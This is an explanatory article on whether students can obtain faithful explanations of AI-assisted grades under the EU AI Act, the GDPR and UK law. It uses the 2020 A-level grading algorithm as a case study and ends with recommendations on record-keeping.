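The company that supplies a high-risk system is its *provider*, and a school that uses it is a *deployer*. Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the measures that let people oversee it. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to explain its output.

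Article 26 requires the school to assign competent people to oversee the system and to tell students that the system makes or helps make decisions about them. The school must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. The law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private university could therefore keep using an older grading system indefinitely without complying, as long as the system's design doesn't change significantly.

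The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then and the rest were still in development.

### The right to an explanation under Article 86

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the official text of the student's right to an explanation. The right applies if a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the student considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The student can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

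The student makes the request to the school, not the software company. The right also covers decisions that a teacher makes with the system's help, so a school can't avoid it by having someone approve each grade. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It is unclear whether students can use Article 86 now. The article is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, a copy that predates the revision, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so a student who relied on it today would be making an untested argument.

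### Automated decisions under data-protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person affected generally has the right to have a human review it, to give their own view and to contest it. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

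Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled the question in a case about a customer in Austria. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

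The Court added that it could be appropriate to give people a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the organisation claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

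The weakness of these rules for students is that they cover only decisions made without human involvement, and most schools have a teacher approve each grade. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A grading system might fall under that ruling if the teacher accepts nearly every grade it proposes, but a student would have to prove that the teacher does this.

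### Whether a plausible explanation would be enough

The words "actually applied" are the best argument that the law requires faithfulness. If the school tells the invented student that the reason was "too few videos", it describes a procedure the model didn't apply and data the model didn't use. A counterfactual explanation is also either true or false of the model.

The purpose of the right supports the same conclusion. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to recognise a breach of their rights and decide whether to complain. A false reason hinders this by leading the student to dispute the wrong thing.

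However, neither law mentions faithfulness or sets a minimum score on any test of it. Bellas and colleagues point out that the AI Act doesn't explicitly require AI to be explainable. The main elements of a decision may differ from the workings of a model. If a teacher adopts a proposed grade and justifies it from the rubric, the school could argue that the teacher's reasons are the main elements, regardless of why the software proposed it.

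BEUC replies that the Court's reading of the GDPR should also apply to Article 86 because the wording is the same. That overstates the similarity. Both texts use the word "meaningful", but the GDPR refers to the logic of the automated decision, while Article 86 refers to the system's role and the decision's main elements. The shared purpose of the two rights is a better reason for reading them alike.

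Knowingly giving a false explanation of an automated decision would probably breach the GDPR. The case against an untested explanation is weaker, because neither law requires the school to run a deletion test or measure how often its software gives false reasons. Students can rarely tell a false explanation from a true one, so a plausible false one would usually go undetected unless a regulator or court examined the system. Unfaithful explanations may therefore be common even if they are unlawful.

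When a language model grades essays, nobody may know which principles it actually applied, so presenting the model's own rationale as the procedure it followed would be risky. A school is safer reporting the model's inputs, the results of any reruns, and whether the teacher changed the proposed grade.

### Britain and the A-level grades of 2020

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restriction on automated decisions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The restrictions are tighter for sensitive data, such as health records. The British rules apply only when there is no "meaningful human involvement", and the 2025 Act contains no list of high-risk educational uses. A British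 student whose teacher has meaningfully reviewed a proposed grade therefore has no equivalent to the right in Article 86.

Britain also had the best-known dispute over algorithmic grades. Because of the pandemic, the government cancelled the 2020 A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. In each subject, schools estimated every student's grade and ranked the students. The exam regulator, Ofqual, designed a formula that predicted each school's spread of grades, mainly from its results in the previous three years, and adjusted for the current students' results in earlier exams. Ofqual then assigned those grades to students in rank order. Students in very small classes received their teachers' estimated grades.

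Suppose the formula allowed two A grades in a class of 20. The student ranked third would get a B, even if the teachers had estimated an A and the student's work was as good as any A in the country. About 39 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates.

On results day, Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on the method. Once the results were out, students could also ask for their estimated grade and rank. But appeals were narrow in scope, and students had to make them through their schools.

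| What decided the grade | Could the student find it out? | Could an appeal challenge it? |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | Yes, from the technical report | No |
| The school's past results | Partly, from published results | Yes, if the data were wrong or, in limited circumstances, unrepresentative |
| The teachers' ranking | Yes, on request | Not the teachers' judgement, only a mistake in submitting it |

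Students didn't automatically get an explanation of their grade. For the student ranked third, it could have been one sentence: "The formula allowed your class two A grades, and your teachers ranked you third." That would have been faithful and easy to understand, and it would have shown the student that they couldn't use their own work to contest the result.

Explanations of single grades would also have missed a fault that people could see only by comparing results across many schools. Small classes, which are more common in fee-paying schools, had an advantage because they kept their teachers' estimates, which were generous on average.

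EU data-protection law still applied in Britain at the time, but Ofqual maintained that the grades weren't automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff took part. The teachers had supplied the ranking, but they couldn't change the grade that the formula produced from it. No court fully tested Ofqual's argument. After four days of protests, the authorities abandoned the formula and gave students their teachers' estimate wherever it was higher.

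Ofqual's argument would not work under Article 86, which covers decisions that people make with a system's help. But Article 86 might not cover the formula, because the AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and a fixed statistical rule may not qualify.

### Records for a challenge

The A-level students knew the method but had few ways to challenge its result. With commercial software, a student may not even be able to establish what happened unless the school recorded it at the time.

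| Record | What it allows someone to check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs the model received | Whether the data were correct and complete | The gradebook missed an approved extension |
| The model version, settings and warning threshold | Whether a rerun uses the model that made the decision | The vendor has since retrained the model |
| The original output | What the software contributed | The screen shows only the final grade |
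| The explanation method, its numbers and the text shown | Which question the explanation answered, and whether the words match the numbers | A language model reversed the direction of a reason |
| Human changes, with the time and reason | Who decided, and whether anyone reviewed the output | A teacher accepted 30 grades in one minute |

When a language model assigns a grade, the inputs include the full prompt, the rubric and any sample essays. If the screen showed a mark for each criterion, the school should also keep the vendor's evidence that the model judges the criteria separately.

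The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because a student who gets a final grade in June could appeal against a mark from the previous October. Schools should keep the records until the last deadline for an appeal has passed, then delete them because they contain personal data. Vendors also retire old models, after which a decision can't be rerun. The software could avoid this by running a few counterfactuals when it makes the decision and saving the results.

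A school also needs information that logs don't contain. Bellas and colleagues want developers to disclose where their training data came from, how good the data are and how they processed them. They also want AI systems to come with explanations of how accurate their outputs are, and they stress that educators should be able to tell students, parents and colleagues why they use a particular tool. A school can ask for the data disclosures and accuracy explanations before it signs a contract, but justifying the tool is its own responsibility. If it can't do that, it will struggle to defend a grade the tool proposed.

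Suppose a school moves the invented student to a remedial class because the model's estimate of 70 per cent is above the school's warning line of 50. The student asks which data the model used, and the record lists late work and low quiz marks. The student had an extension for the late work, so they use the GDPR's right to have inaccurate data corrected. The school reruns the same version of the model on the corrected data and gets 20 per cent. A teacher then reconsiders the placement.

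If the school refuses, the student can complain to the data-protection authority and, once the AI Act's rules apply, to the national authority that enforces them. BEUC wants deployers to give explanations without being asked, and to give written reasons within a short deadline if they refuse one. The second proposal would help students most, because a written refusal gives the authority something specific to examine.
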